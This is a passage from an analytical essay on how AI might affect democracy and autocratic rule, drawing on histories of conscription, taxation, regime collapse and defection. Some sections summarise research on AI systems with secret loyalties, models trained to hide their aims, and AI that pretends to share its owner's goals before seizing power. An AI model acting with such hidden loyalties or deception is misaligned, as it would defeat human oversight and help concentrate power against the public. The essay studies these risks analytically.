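But conscription and political rights have often existed without each other. Prussia conscripted men for a century while giving richer taxpayers far more influence in elections to its own parliament. Black Americans served in both world wars, yet most of those in the South could not vote until 1965. New Zealand gave women the vote in 1893, in peacetime, when nobody expected them to fight.

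Fear of revolt is another possible explanation for the same reforms. Earl Grey reportedly said his 1832 British electoral reform was meant "to prevent the necessity of revolution". Von Knebel doubts that such fear was the main cause of democracy, partly because countries with many privately owned guns are no more democratic than others. Gun ownership is a poor test, since an unarmed crowd or a general strike can also frighten a government.

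Britain stopped conscripting men in 1960 and the United States in 1973, and neither country took the vote away from anyone as a result. So even if mass armies helped people win the vote, they do not seem to have been necessary for keeping it.

### Rulers who could tax without asking

In *The Decline and Rise of Democracy* (2020), the political scientist David Stasavage argues that early forms of democracy arose because rulers who could not tell how much their subjects produced had to negotiate with people who could. A medieval king who wanted money for a war called an assembly because its members knew what their towns could afford and could get people to pay. An emperor whose officials surveyed the fields had less need to negotiate.

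Stasavage and Ali Ahmed tested this on a standard sample of 186 societies that anthropologists have studied. Rulers more often governed with a council where farmland quality varied widely over short distances, which made harvests hard for outsiders to estimate. Councils were less common where the ruler had a bureaucracy that could estimate them. On Stasavage's figures, the emperors of Song China, who had no parliament, collected about 10 per cent of their country's output in tax, while medieval kings of England and France collected around 1 per cent.

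These are correlations, and a strong ruler might have built a bureaucracy because he had already got rid of his council. They still point to a kind of dependence that AI could end even if people kept their jobs. A government may still need people's money but no longer need their cooperation to find it. Satellite estimates of each county's crop might have saved lives in China in 1959, but a ruler could also have used them to work out how much he could take without consulting anybody.

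British and American employers have deducted income tax from wages since the 1940s, and tax offices now get much of the information they need directly from employers and banks. Parliaments in established democracies long ago lost their role as a source of information about taxpayers, but they kept the power to set taxes. Stasavage attributes this to the order of events. Assemblies established before the state acquired a strong bureaucracy could survive and control it, as they did in England, but rulers who already had such a bureaucracy seldom let assemblies develop.

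### Would an established democracy survive?

Von Knebel applies this literature to a future in which AI does most work. He identifies three conditions that helped democracies emerge and three that helped them last, and finds reasons for concern about all six.

| Condition | How it helped democracy | What automation might do |
|---|---|---|
| Growth with falling inequality | The rich had less to fear from voters | Growth continues, but inequality may rise |
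| Mass armies | Rulers traded votes for service | Armies need fewer people |
| Demand for educated workers | Workers could bargain for more | Employers need fewer of them |
| Innovation and growth | Democracies outperformed rivals | AI could innovate under any government |
| Success in war | Democracies had motivated soldiers and better weapons | Autocracies could buy or build similar systems |
| Handling information | Democracies corrected mistakes sooner | Autocracies could process more information centrally |

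He considers the last advantage the most likely to disappear, although frightened subordinates may corrupt an autocrat's data however well he processes it. Apart from these doubts about individual rows, the method makes a gloomy answer likely, because von Knebel chose to concentrate on conditions that automation would probably affect. He largely set aside others that he considered less central, including democratic neighbours and long experience of political competition. Yet Stasavage's history and the Norwegian case suggest that a democracy can rely on experience and existing institutions when rulers need people less.

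Other evidence supports some optimism. *The Intelligence Curse* cites a 2019 study by Tania Masi and Roberto Ricciuti, which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those that were already relatively democratic did not. Pensioners in rich democracies do little paid work, mostly cannot fight, and receive more from the government than they pay in income tax, but few politicians dare to cut their pensions, because pensioners vote in large numbers.

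Other precedents are less reassuring. Venezuela had been a democracy for four decades when it elected Hugo Chávez in 1998, and it later became an autocracy while depending on oil revenue. This case can support either side, since oil money had also helped keep the peace between the country's political parties during those decades. Ellis Goldberg, Erik Wibbels and Eric Mvukiyehe found in 2008 that elections were less competitive in U.S. states that depended more on natural resources, even though all the states were under the same federal constitution.

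Hungary illustrates a different weakness in the argument. Orbán's government needed its people's taxes and labour throughout, but it still took over the courts and the media. Elected governments elsewhere had the same needs and also weakened the checks on their power. Dependence seems to have done more to limit how far these governments went and how long they lasted than to stop them from starting.

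An established democracy would probably keep its institutions for some time after its government came to need people less. Its politicians would still depend on voters as long as they could not avoid elections. But past democracies lost only one kind of dependence at a time. Britain still relied on its workers after it ended conscription, and Norway still relied on its taxpayers after it found oil. Pensioners vote without working, but they are a minority in countries where other people work. AI could reduce the need for workers, taxpayers, officials and soldiers within the same few decades, and no country's history shows what an elected government does then. Autocracies have fewer such institutions to lose, and for them the evidence from oil is direct enough to justify expecting harm.

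### Taxing the use of AI

*Position* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) proposes a *token tax* to replace some of the revenue governments would lose as wages shrink. A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word, and AI companies commonly charge by the number of tokens a model reads and writes. Under a 10 per cent tax, a company that billed $1 for tokens would owe the government 10 cents.

To show why governments might need such a tax, Irwin and colleagues use a formula from the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood for the most that taxes on labour can raise as a share of national income:

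(1 − *α*) / (1 + *ε*(1 − *α*))

Here *α* is the share of income that goes to owners of capital, 1 − *α* is the share that goes to workers, and *ε* measures how strongly taxable work shrinks in response to tax. If workers receive 60 per cent of income and *ε* is 1, the limit is 0.6 / 1.6, or 37.5 per cent of national income. If their share falls to 20 per cent, the limit falls to about 17 per cent, far below what most rich countries now spend.

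The tax would apply only to final customers. A company that used a chatbot to deal with another business would pay nothing, so the tax would do less to discourage investment. Governments would collect it where people use the AI, which would give some revenue to countries without AI companies. A corporation tax is easier to avoid, because a company can record its profits in a country with low rates.

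The main difficulty is enforcement. Irwin and colleagues want the cloud companies that run the models to check token counts independently. If that failed, an auditor would charge a standard amount based on average use, an idea they take from how Norway taxes oil companies. As a last resort, auditors would examine how the model produced its output. They admit that the first two methods do not yet work reliably, and that a company running an open model on its own machines could escape the system. Governments might also face retaliation, as European countries did when the United States threatened tariffs over their taxes on digital services. A tax on computation would be simpler to audit, but a company could halve its bill by using half the computation to produce the same answer.

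Irwin and colleagues present the token tax partly as a defence against disempowerment and want governments to pass it while they still have a reason to care about citizens. They overstate the warning from oil states, writing that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is untrue of Saudi Arabia and Oman. More importantly, a government that lived on token taxes would still get most of its money from AI. The tax could pay for pensions and schools, but it would not by itself give the government a reason to provide them.

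The design keeps the government partly dependent on ordinary people, because a tax on final customers would raise less if most households became poor. But much of the tax would probably reach households as higher prices rather than as a bill from the state. Someone who pays a little more for a chatbot may never know that she is paying a tax, unlike the residents of Kananga, who met a tax collector at the door.

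## What ended unaccountable rule in the past, and could AI prevent it?

A government that lives on revenue from AI still needs somebody to carry out its orders. Dictators have often lost power because soldiers, officials or allies stopped serving them, which political scientists call *defection*. A ruler whose orders went to machines would have less reason to fear defection. The worst outcome that writers on AI risk describe is *lock-in*, in which nobody inside or outside a country can change its regime. No past regime achieved this, but the historical record shows what brought unaccountable regimes down and how much their fall depended on people who could refuse orders.

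### How autocrats and their regimes have fallen

Most dictators who are forced from power are removed by people they work with. In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), the political scientist Milan Svolik counted 303 autocrats who left office by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. Coups removed 205 of them, or 68 per cent. Popular uprisings removed 32, public pressure for democracy another 30, assassins 20 and foreign powers 16. Svolik thinks repression creates part of the danger. A ruler who needs the army to hold down the population has to give it weapons, money and influence, which it can then use against him.

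Good Authority's *autocrats now more vulnerable to being ousted by revolt* reports that revolts accounted for 4 per cent of autocrats' exits during the Cold War and 12 per cent afterwards, while coups declined.

A regime often survives its leader. After Islamic extremists assassinated President Anwar Sadat of Egypt in 1981, Hosni Mubarak, a member of the same inner circle, took over and little changed. Geddes, Wright and Frantz therefore count leaders and regimes separately in *Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions*. They define a regime by the rules, often unwritten, that decide who can lead and whose interests the leader must consider. Among the 280 autocratic regimes they identified between 1946 and 2010, about 45 per cent of changes of leader also ended the regime. More than half of the regimes that ended gave way to another autocracy, as when clerics replaced the Shah of Iran in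 1979. Fewer than a quarter of changes of leader led to democracy.

In an average year, about 13 per cent of military regimes collapsed, compared with about 2 per cent of monarchies. In what Geddes and colleagues call personalist dictatorships, one man controls policy and appointments, so he and his regime tend to fall together. Democracy is less likely to follow than after other dictatorships. Of these rulers, 69 per cent were exiled, imprisoned or killed after losing power, compared with 37 per cent of those who led through a dominant party. A ruler who replaced his party and army with obedient machines would be an extreme personalist dictator. He would have strong reasons to hold on to power, and no institution would be left that could credibly promise him a safe retirement.

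Daniel Treisman examined every transition to democracy since 1800 in *Democracy by Mistake* (2020) and found that theories of deliberate choice, such as rulers granting the vote in return for military service, could explain about a third of them at most. In the rest, rulers who were trying to keep power made mistakes. They called elections they went on to lose, started wars, ignored unrest, or began limited reforms they could not control. Good advice from an AI system might prevent some of these errors. But a system that told a ruler what he wanted to hear could also cause them, for example by leading him to call an election he was sure to lose.

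### Do peaceful movements win by causing defections?

According to the best-known research on popular revolts, peaceful ones are unusually good at causing defections. In 2008 Stephan and Chenoweth reported that major nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006 succeeded 53 per cent of the time and violent ones 26 per cent. *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (Chenoweth 2020) updates these figures to 51 and 26 per cent, based on 565 campaigns that had ended by 2019. A campaign counts as a success if it overthrows a government or wins independence for a territory within a year of its peak.

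Chenoweth attributes the difference to size. More people will join a march than a guerrilla army, and a large and varied crowd is more likely to include the relatives, neighbours and customers of the people who keep the regime running. In Serbia in 2000, police ignored orders to shoot at demonstrators. In South Africa, strikes, boycotts and sanctions led many white business owners to support the movement against apartheid. According to Levine's summary of *Why Civil Resistance Works*, members of the security forces defected in 60 per cent of the larger nonviolent campaigns.

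Other researchers dispute the figures. In *Debunking the Myths Behind Nonviolent Civil Resistance* (2020), Alexei Anisin added campaigns that earlier counts had omitted, including some from the nineteenth century, and put the nonviolent success rate at 48 per cent. He also argues that many movements counted as peaceful involved unarmed violence, such as rioting. Dworschak reran the original analysis in *Civil resistance in the streetlight* (2023) and did not find the evidence conclusive. Crabtree and Holbein go further in *How Strong Is the Evidence for Peaceful Resistance?* (2026). They allege that Chenoweth and Stephan's 2011 book, *Why Civil Resistance Works*, misreported some results in ways that favoured its conclusion. The book's website now carries an erratum and thirteen pages of corrected tables, dated April 2026. In August, Chenoweth and Stephan replied with a paper that calls the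 evidence "surprisingly strong", which is listed on Chenoweth's *Data Projects* page.

Corrected tables won't settle whether peaceful methods cause success, because movements choose their methods. People may take up arms mainly where peaceful protest looks hopeless, in which case violence would have a poor record even if it made no difference to the outcome. The evidence that nonviolence makes security forces more likely to defect is also limited and mixed, according to *Disaggregating Defection* (Dahl, Rivera Celestino and Gates, 2025). But for judging what AI might change, how the methods rank matters less than whether regimes fall when their forces refuse to act. Particular cases provide better evidence of that than the averages.

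Both kinds of campaign have been doing worse. Since 2010 fewer than 34 per cent of nonviolent campaigns and 8 per cent of violent ones have succeeded. Chenoweth mainly blames the movements, which have become smaller and rely too much on demonstrations instead of strikes. Average peak participation fell from 2.7 per cent of the population in the 1990s to 1.3 per cent since 2010. In an interview for Epicenter's *The Lasting Power of Nonviolent Resistance*, Chenoweth also blamed "smart repression", saying that governments had caught up with whatever advantage the internet once gave activists. This repression may be part of why movements are smaller, since people who expect the police to identify them have good reason to stay at home.

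### Leipzig and the Stasi

East Germany's regime collapsed within weeks in 1989, even though its secret police, the Stasi, had roughly one informer or full-time employee for every 60 inhabitants. The Stasi had up to 189,000 informers that year, in a country of 16.4 million.

Protesters had been marching in Leipzig on Monday evenings. Before the march on 9 October, the authorities assembled about 8,000 police, soldiers and factory militiamen. A local newspaper had printed a militia commander's letter promising to defend socialism with weapons if necessary, and people expected a massacre. Some militiamen stayed away. Three local party secretaries joined the conductor Kurt Masur in an appeal for calm, which the authorities broadcast over the city's loudspeakers.

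About 70,000 people marched in Leipzig, far more than the security forces had expected. Helmut Hackenberg, the acting head of the party there, telephoned Berlin for instructions. Egon Krenz, the member of the national leadership responsible for security, said he would call back. Hackenberg did not wait, and the police and troops were ordered to hold back unless attacked. Krenz called to approve this after the crowd had passed. No one with authority was willing to order the shooting, so the police and troops did not have to mutiny to prevent it. The following Monday about 120,000 people marched. The party removed its leader, Erich Honecker, two days later, and the Berlin Wall opened on 9 November.

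The regime had protected itself by using surveillance to deal with dissidents one at a time. The Stasi could have a teacher dismissed or a student expelled, which deterred others. This stopped working when tens of thousands of people marched together. The police could not arrest them all, and although the Stasi could identify marchers, it had no way to make policemen shoot them. As the marches grew, people still at home saw that many others shared their opinion.

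The Stasi also knew that the public was angry. Throughout 1989 its officers reported anger about shortages and travel restrictions, but Honecker later said he had paid these reports little attention because they contained what he could find in the Western media. Informers could not solve the country's economic problems or close the border between Hungary and Austria, through which thousands of East Germans left that September. Soviet tanks had crushed an uprising in East Germany in 1953, but in 1989 Mikhail Gorbachev kept more than 300,000 Soviet troops there in their barracks.

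AI would therefore have helped Honecker more by enforcing his decisions than by listening to more conversations. A system that identified all 70,000 marchers and cancelled their wages or travel permits by morning would have needed few policemen. Officials in Zhengzhou did something similar on a small scale when they changed the health codes of would-be protesters. Such penalties might not have stopped the next march, since they would have given the marchers and their families a new grievance.

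### Moscow, Beijing and the soldiers' choice

On 19 August 1991 a group that included the Soviet defence minister and the head of the KGB, the security service, announced that it had taken power. It was holding Gorbachev at his holiday house in Crimea and sent tanks into Moscow. But it failed to arrest Boris Yeltsin, the elected president of Russia, then the largest Soviet republic. Yeltsin climbed onto a tank outside the Russian parliament and called for a general strike. Major Sergei Yevdokimov had his few tanks defend the building instead of threatening it. The next night, officers of Alpha, an elite KGB unit, refused to storm the parliament. Three young men died in a clash with armoured vehicles nearby, and on 21 August the defence minister ordered the troops out. The Soviet Union ceased to exist that December.

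Conscience was probably only part of the reason. In *Seizing Power* (2014), the political scientist Naunihal Singh argues that soldiers in a coup mostly want to avoid fighting one another, so they join the side they expect the others to join. The Moscow plotters gave soldiers little reason to expect them to win. Yeltsin was free, and the hands of the plotters' nominal leader visibly shook at a televised press conference.

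Soldiers' refusal to obey protects people only when enough of them refuse at once, or when the person who refuses is hard to replace. In May 1989, Major General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against protesters in Beijing. China's leadership had him arrested and found other officers, and in June the army killed at least several hundred people. In October 1993, Yeltsin ordered tanks to shell the Russian parliament during a conflict with its members, and the army obeyed after some hesitation.

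### The Saturday Night Massacre

Officials in democracies have also refused orders, and the consequences depended heavily on what other institutions did next. In 1973 Archibald Cox, the special prosecutor investigating the break-in at the Democratic Party's Watergate offices, demanded recordings that President Nixon had made of his own conversations. On Saturday 20 October Nixon told his attorney general, Elliot Richardson, to dismiss Cox. Richardson, who had promised the Senate that he would protect Cox's independence, resigned. His deputy, William Ruckelshaus, also refused and lost his post. Robert Bork, the next in line, carried out the order.

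The refusals made it impossible to pass off Cox's dismissal as routine, although they did not save his job. Protests poured into Congress, members introduced resolutions to impeach Nixon, and within three days he agreed to hand over the first tapes. A new prosecutor took the case for the remaining tapes to the Supreme Court and won in July 1974. Nixon resigned two weeks later. Two resignations could have this effect because journalists could report them, Congress could act on them and the courts were still independent, whereas most people in Beijing knew nothing about Xu's refusal.

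### Three ways AI could remove these checks

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that advanced AI could let a small group, or even one person, seize power in an established democracy. It cites the Saturday Night Massacre as an example of refusal restraining a leader. The three risks it describes would all require AI far more capable than the systems that existed when it was published in April 2025. Its argument does not depend on an estimate of how many leaders would try to seize power this way.

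*Singular loyalty* means that AI systems in the army or government obey one leader above all else. In one scenario from Davidson and colleagues, a country under threat hurriedly buys robots to replace its soldiers. The makers train them to follow both the law and the head of state, without making clear which comes first if the two conflict. Nobody planned a coup, but the robots would carry out some illegal orders. Such robots would remove the check that operated in Leipzig and Moscow. Hackenberg could hesitate because he couldn't predict how the people in his forces would react. Davidson and colleagues admit that a better rule is hard to write, because leaders have legitimate authority, and in a constitutional crisis even judges may disagree about what is lawful.

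An AI system has a *secret loyalty* if it appears to serve an institution while working for somebody else. Conspirators in the past had to recruit accomplices, any of whom might refuse or inform on them. Secret loyalties could remove this powerful check on people who want to seize power. Davidson and colleagues worry most about executives of AI companies, particularly once AI systems do most of the work of building their successors and few employees would notice a change. The evidence is thin. Researchers had trained models to hide their aims, but Davidson and colleagues called the deception basic and easy to discover. Tools for detecting deception may improve alongside ways of hiding it, but they would help only if independent inspectors had enough access to the models and AI good enough to examine them.

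*Exclusive access* means that a few people control AI far better than anybody else's. Rivals have usually restrained one another because they had comparable weapons, advice and skill. The coups Svolik studied happened because a dictator's colleagues could match him once they acted together, and Yeltsin could resist because he too had advisers, allies and a public platform. If AI begins to speed up its own development, the leading company or government could pull far ahead. Its leaders might then cite security as a reason to keep the best systems to themselves. A leader with much better strategic advice than his opponents would also find it easier to weaken democracy by legal means, as Orbán did.

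These arguments are about future systems, and history only partly supports their premises. Rulers have needed cooperation, and regimes have ended when people withdrew it. But rulers can usually find replacements like Bork, so AI would remove a check that already fails often. The loss would be greatest in the rare crises when very many people refuse at once. A ruler would not need to automate everything, because coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the rest of the army did not intervene.

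Machines could also refuse unlawful orders more reliably than people. If every system in an army did so, a president could not do what Nixon did and move on to the next in line. But the people who control the training could remove these refusals, and governments may not accept them in the first place. In the dispute between Anthropic and the Department of War, Judge Katsas treated trained refusals as a danger to military operations.

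### Facial recognition and protest in China

AI already seems to help one autocracy, China, contain unrest. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), the economists Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman examined about three million Chinese government contracts from 2013 to 2019, along with news reports of local protests. They found that local authorities bought more facial-recognition technology for the police in the months after a protest.

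It was harder to find out whether the cameras reduced protests, because police buy them where they expect trouble. Places with many cameras could therefore have more protests even if the cameras worked. Beraja and his co-authors got around this by using the weather, since people are more likely to protest on fine days. Where the police had already bought a lot of the technology, good weather led to fewer protests than it did elsewhere. The companies that won the contracts also developed about 49 per cent more software products in the following two years, some of them for private customers. The economists conclude that AI and autocracy may strengthen each other, because spending on repression funds innovation that makes repression more effective.

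News reports are a weak measure of unrest in a country that censors its press. If places that bought more cameras also suppressed more news, recorded protests would fall by more than actual ones. Most local protests in China concern matters such as unpaid wages or seized land and do not threaten the national government, so the study doesn't show whether facial recognition makes the regime last longer. In November 2022 crowds in several cities protested against Covid lockdowns, and the government abandoned most of its restrictions within two weeks. As in Leipzig, surveillance did not stop a sudden protest by many people at once, but police later used phone data and facial recognition to find some of the protesters.

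In a later working paper, the same four economists found that autocracies and weak democracies were more likely than other countries to import this technology from China, especially in years of unrest. They did not find this pattern for AI imported from the United States. The political scientist Xu Xu reported in 2021 that Chinese counties with more digital surveillance arrested more activists and spent less on public services. This supports the concern that a government that knows who its opponents are has less reason to keep everyone else content. In *Political survival in autocracies in the AI era*, Félix, Duarte and colleagues accept that AI correlates with lower unrest, but argue that the field still lacks a theory that accounts for how little dictators and their opponents know about one another.

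### How long could a regime last?

Small changes in a regime's yearly risk of falling have large effects over time. If the chance of falling in any year is *p*, the chance of lasting *n* years is (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

| Yearly chance of falling | Chance of lasting 50 years | 200 years | 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13% (military regimes since 1946) | 0.1% | Almost none | Almost none |
| 5% | 8% | 0.004% | Almost none |
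| 2% (monarchies since 1946) | 36% | 2% | Almost none |
| 1% | 61% | 13% | 0.004% |
| 0.1% | 95% | 82% | 37% |

AI could do great harm by helping a regime last longer, even if the regime could still fall. If AI cut a regime's yearly risk of falling from 5 per cent to 1 per cent, its chance of lasting 50 years would rise from 8 to 61 per cent, and most people born under it would live much of their lives under it. Even a few more years can matter, since the Khmer Rouge killed about a quarter of Cambodia's population in only four.

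*Stable totalitarianism*, which 80,000 Hours describes as total control by a state that lasts for many centuries or for ever, is a much stronger claim. To have an even chance of lasting a thousand years, a regime would need a yearly risk of falling below 0.07 per cent, about a thirtieth of the rate for monarchies. Suppose a regime faces a yearly risk of 2 per cent from a coup and 1 per cent each from an uprising, a foreign attack and an economic collapse, or about 5 per cent in total. Even if AI eliminated coups and uprisings, the remaining risk of about 2 per cent would leave the regime almost no chance of surviving a thousand years.

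The calculation assumes that the risk stays the same every year, but that risk might fall as a regime entrenches itself, or rise suddenly when a ruler dies or a new technology appears. Anyone who claims lock-in therefore has to explain why every serious danger to the regime would almost disappear and never return.

### What might still bring it down

**Foreign rivals** ended the rule of the Nazis and the Khmer Rouge. But foreign powers removed only 16 of Svolik's 303 autocrats, and nuclear weapons make invasion even less likely. Outside influence has often worked indirectly, as when Gorbachev declined to rescue Honecker. It would mostly disappear if one state came to dominate all the others, which AI might make more feasible. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, argues that AI could compress a century of technological progress into a decade.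 At that speed, a one-year lead would equal about ten years of ordinary progress. The leading country's rivals would have strong reasons to use espionage, alliances or war to stop it before the gap grew that large.

**Conflict within the elite** has been the greatest danger to dictators, and it is the danger that obedient machines would reduce most directly. It might reappear among the people who maintain the machines. An engineer who could change a robot army's instructions would have the kind of leverage generals used to have. A ruler could give that job to AI too, but he would then have to trust systems he probably could not check himself.

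80,000 Hours also lists succession among the problems that have ended totalitarian states, but a ruler's death in office has seldom been enough by itself. Andrea Kendall-Taylor and Erica Frantz studied 79 dictators who died in office between 1946 and 2014 and found that the regime survived in about nine cases out of ten. Policy does tend to change, as it did in China after Mao. 80,000 Hours suggests that a dictator could leave AI systems in charge with instructions to pursue his goals forever, and use error correction, which compares copies and repairs differences, to keep those goals from drifting. But even an instruction that is preserved exactly may not make sense in a later century.

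**Economic failure** weakened the Soviet Union and East Germany. Geddes and colleagues argue that earlier research underestimated this danger because it counted only collapses that led to democracy. Still, North Korea's rulers survived a 1990s famine that killed hundreds of thousands of people. If AI did most of the work, a regime could probably withstand strikes and an unhappy workforce, but it would still depend on data centres, power stations and imported chips, which accidents, sanctions or sabotage could disrupt.

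**Unreliable AI** is the objection most specific to these scenarios. Thousands of copies of one model could all fail in the same way on the same day, whereas human soldiers make different mistakes. A ruler could use several different models, but would then have to keep all of them loyal. Davidson and colleagues also consider AI that only pretends to share its owner's goals. Such systems might help somebody seize power and later take it for themselves, which would end the dictator's rule without returning any power to the public.

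80,000 Hours puts the chance of stable totalitarianism over roughly the next century below 1 per cent. Even if technology makes permanent rule possible and a dictator attempts it, the organisation gives him only a 5 per cent chance of success, partly because it expects the rest of the world to resist. The economist Bryan Caplan gives a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government will arise in the next thousand years and last for at least another thousand. Neither estimate comes from data, and they cover different periods and outcomes.

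Historical failure rates are a good reason to doubt confident predictions of permanent rule, but they can't justify putting its probability close to zero, because AI might change those rates. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that an AI-backed regime would face a 5 per cent risk of falling each year, and a 10 per cent chance that AI would reduce that yearly risk to 0.1 per cent. The regime would then have nearly a 4 per cent chance of lasting a thousand years, almost all of it from the unlikely case in which AI reduces the risk.

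## How far does this history apply to AI?

Everything we know about unaccountable power, including the failure rates of past regimes, comes from states that people ran. Anyone who applies this evidence to AI assumes that AI resembles the past in the respects that matter. Writers on AI differ considerably in how carefully they defend that assumption and how much their conclusions depend on it.

### What writers on AI infer from the past

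The simplest claim comes from 80,000 Hours, which writes that history shows unchecked power "can lead to tyranny and atrocities" and uses the Khmer Rouge as its main example. It gives two reasons to expect something similar from people who seize power with AI. People willing to seize power probably have other bad traits, and anyone whose power is secure can disregard other people's interests once those interests become inconvenient. It admits that this reasoning feels "more brittle" than the plain intuition that a handful of people shouldn't control the future.

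The historian Jill Lepore goes further in *The Rise and Fall of the Artificial State* (2026). In Texas Public Radio's *Author Jill Lepore discusses new book* (2026), she describes the artificial state as a successor to liberal democracy, in which companies control public discourse and machines do much of the work of government. In *Rule by automation*, Szalai explains that Lepore traces the artificial state from the census through identification numbers to the data centre, and that it began with a "perfectly sensible" wish to make government more efficient. Lepore thinks most of it happened by accident. For example, pollsters switched from knocking on doors to telephoning, and nobody had reason to object. She infers that many harmless steps can add up to the loss of self-government, much as the FBI's list of targets grew one group at a time.

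In *Power and Progress* (2023), the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson cover a thousand years of technology, from medieval farming to computers. *Silicon Sovereigns* (2026), a review essay on AI and international law, explains that they reject the assumption that machines which raise productivity also raise wages. In their account, ordinary people gained from industrialisation because they organised and forced employers and governments to share the proceeds. Since the 1970s, American companies have mostly used computers to replace or monitor workers, while unions have weakened. Acemoglu and Johnson infer that the effects of a technology depend on who chooses how to use it and who is strong enough to resist.

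In *Artificial Intelligence and the Past, Present, and Future of Democracy*, the philosopher Mathias Risse describes equipment that democracies have used, including the slotted stone that Athenians used to pick council members by lot and the water clock that limited speeches. His best example is the secret ballot printed by the government, which most Americans used by 1896. It made votes harder to buy, but made voting harder for people who couldn't read. Risse concludes that modern democracy cannot work without technology, although technology is not its "natural ally".

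Risse's conclusion is the safest of these because it needs only a few examples of each effect, but it barely indicates which effect to expect from AI. Acemoglu and Johnson compare periods when workers shared the gains with periods when they didn't, so they can ask what differed. Their remedy may not carry over to AI, though. Hollywood's writers won limits on AI by striking in 2023, but studios still needed writers then.

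Lepore and Risse also did not reach their views independently. Risse takes his history of the ballot from an article by Lepore, and one of her *New Yorker* essays drew on Risse, according to the Edmond & Lily Safra Center for Ethics' *New Yorker Article Explores Civic Life in the Machine Age*.

### Choosing cases by how they ended

In 1990 the political scientist Barbara Geddes showed how easily people can draw a false lesson when they study only cases with the outcome they want to explain. Scholars had noticed that South Korea, Taiwan and other fast-growing economies repressed their trade unions, and some concluded that repression helped growth. Geddes looked at a much wider range of developing countries and found little sign of this, because many slow-growing countries had repressed unions too.

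80,000 Hours argues that a small force with AI might seize a country. It cites what it calls extreme examples, coups in which 150 soldiers took power in Gabon, 60 in Dahomey and only 10 in Ghana. These cases show that such coups are possible, but because all of them succeeded, we can't use them to estimate the next small group's odds, with or without AI. When a few soldiers seized Gabon's national radio station in 2019, the security forces defeated them within hours. Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne counted 457 coup attempts worldwide between 1950 and 2010, and about half of them failed.

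The economist Carl Benedikt Frey makes a similar complaint about Lepore, writing that she replaces "the handpicked case study with selective narrative history". A history of the artificial state's rise naturally focuses on the technologies that contributed to it. Lepore knows that other technologies did no such harm. Joanna Kavenna notes that she praises foetal heart monitors and digital libraries, and objects only when "government by machine" overtakes sensible automation. Even so, Lepore told Texas Public Radio that there is "abundant evidence across the world" that digital tools have undermined democracy.

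The evidence on digital media and democracy is more mixed than Lepore suggests. In 2023 Philipp Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues reviewed 496 studies of digital media and politics. Many linked digital media to lower trust in institutions and greater polarisation, but many also linked it to more political participation and knowledge. Lepore also says the damage has been worst in healthy democracies because other countries have "less to unravel". If so, the comparison doesn't show that democracies are more fragile, since a country with few democratic institutions can't lose many.

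### Why "can lead" does not mean "tends to lead"

One atrocity by an unchecked ruler is enough to prove that unchecked power can lead to atrocities. To predict what a new unchecked ruler will do, we also need to know how many such rulers committed none. Suppose there are 200 governments, half of them unchecked, and that nine unchecked governments and one checked government commit atrocities. Unchecked governments then make up 90 per cent of those that commit atrocities, but only 9 per cent of unchecked governments commit any. Someone who heard only the first figure would expect far too many atrocities, but the second figure alone doesn't show that unchecked governments are nine times as likely as the others to commit them.

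In 2003, the political scientist Barbara Harff compared 126 civil wars and regime collapses that began between 1955 and 1997, and found that 35 of them led to genocide or political mass murder. Autocracies in these crises were about three and a half times as likely as democracies to commit such crimes. Harff studied only countries already in crisis, so the rate for autocracies in ordinary times must be much lower. History therefore supports the claim that unchecked power makes atrocities more likely, but not that it usually produces them.

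80,000 Hours mostly writes about what "can" or "could" happen, and its argument doesn't need a stronger claim, because even a small chance of an atrocity could justify a lot of concern if the regime responsible might last for centuries.

Neff (2025), in *Can Democracy Survive AI?*, makes the stronger claim that AI has "inherent tendencies toward centralization and control". She cites Amazon's growth from a bookshop into a supplier of computing power and British police scanning the faces of people at a concert, and reports that two American companies control 55 per cent of the world's cloud computing capacity. These are good reasons to worry about how companies and governments use AI now, but they don't show that AI must centralise power. Risse takes the opposite view, comparing AI to a road network, which can connect people or cut some of them off, depending on its design.

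### Analogies that suit the conclusion

In *Analogies at War* (1992), the political scientist Yuen Foong Khong studied why American leaders sent troops to Vietnam in 1965. He concluded that historical analogies had influenced the decision and were not just used to justify it afterwards. The Korean War made officials think that they could save South Vietnam, and the memory of China's entry into that war made them prefer a limited escalation. But Khong also found that officials tended to choose analogies for superficial resemblances and then cling to them. In 1964 George Ball, a senior diplomat, had pointed out that South Korea, unlike South Vietnam, had a stable government and faced an open invasion, but he did not persuade his colleagues.

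Khong's findings suggest that a writer can sincerely believe a bad analogy. Neff recalls a 2017 lecture in which the researcher Kate Crawford compared AI with fascism. The audience gasped when she pointed out that a large European supercomputer was called Mare Nostrum, "our sea", a phrase Italian Fascists had used for the Mediterranean. Crawford had other arguments, but a computer's name is not evidence of how anyone uses it.

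People can also keep using an analogy after the facts behind it have been called into question. Langdon Winner's 1980 essay on the politics of technology popularized the story that the planner Robert Moses built low bridges on Long Island to keep Black New Yorkers away from a beach. Neff writes that historians largely discount this account of Moses's motives, but she still thinks Winner was right that technologies have politics. That may well be true, but Risse's ballots can serve as evidence for it and the bridges no longer can.

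People who disagree about AI can all find suitable precedents. In *AI Needs You* (2024), Verity Harding uses the space race, in vitro fertilisation and the early internet to argue that the public can shape a new technology. *Silicon Sovereigns* calls these "curious examples", partly because one man, Elon Musk, now dominates American space flight. It suggests public utilities and limits on weapons of mass destruction as better models, but it chose these examples because they turned out well.

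Windows on Theory's *All Watched Over* (2026) uses McCarthyism and the NSA's surveillance to argue against giving a government or a few companies control of AI in the name of safety. It accepts that the Soviet spies and terrorists were real, but says the threat didn't justify the loss of freedom. Someone who wanted tighter control could point out that governments have agreed to keep the smallpox virus in only two laboratories, and few people feel less free as a result.

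*Silicon Sovereigns* also compares today's technology companies with the East India Company and raises the possibility of governments one day nationalising AI companies, as Britain did with the Company in 1858. Comparing their political influence is reasonable. But the Company had stopped trading in the 1830s, so Britain took over a colonial administration rather than a business with customers and competitors. The episode is therefore a poor guide to what would happen if a government took over a working AI company.

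### Listing likenesses and differences

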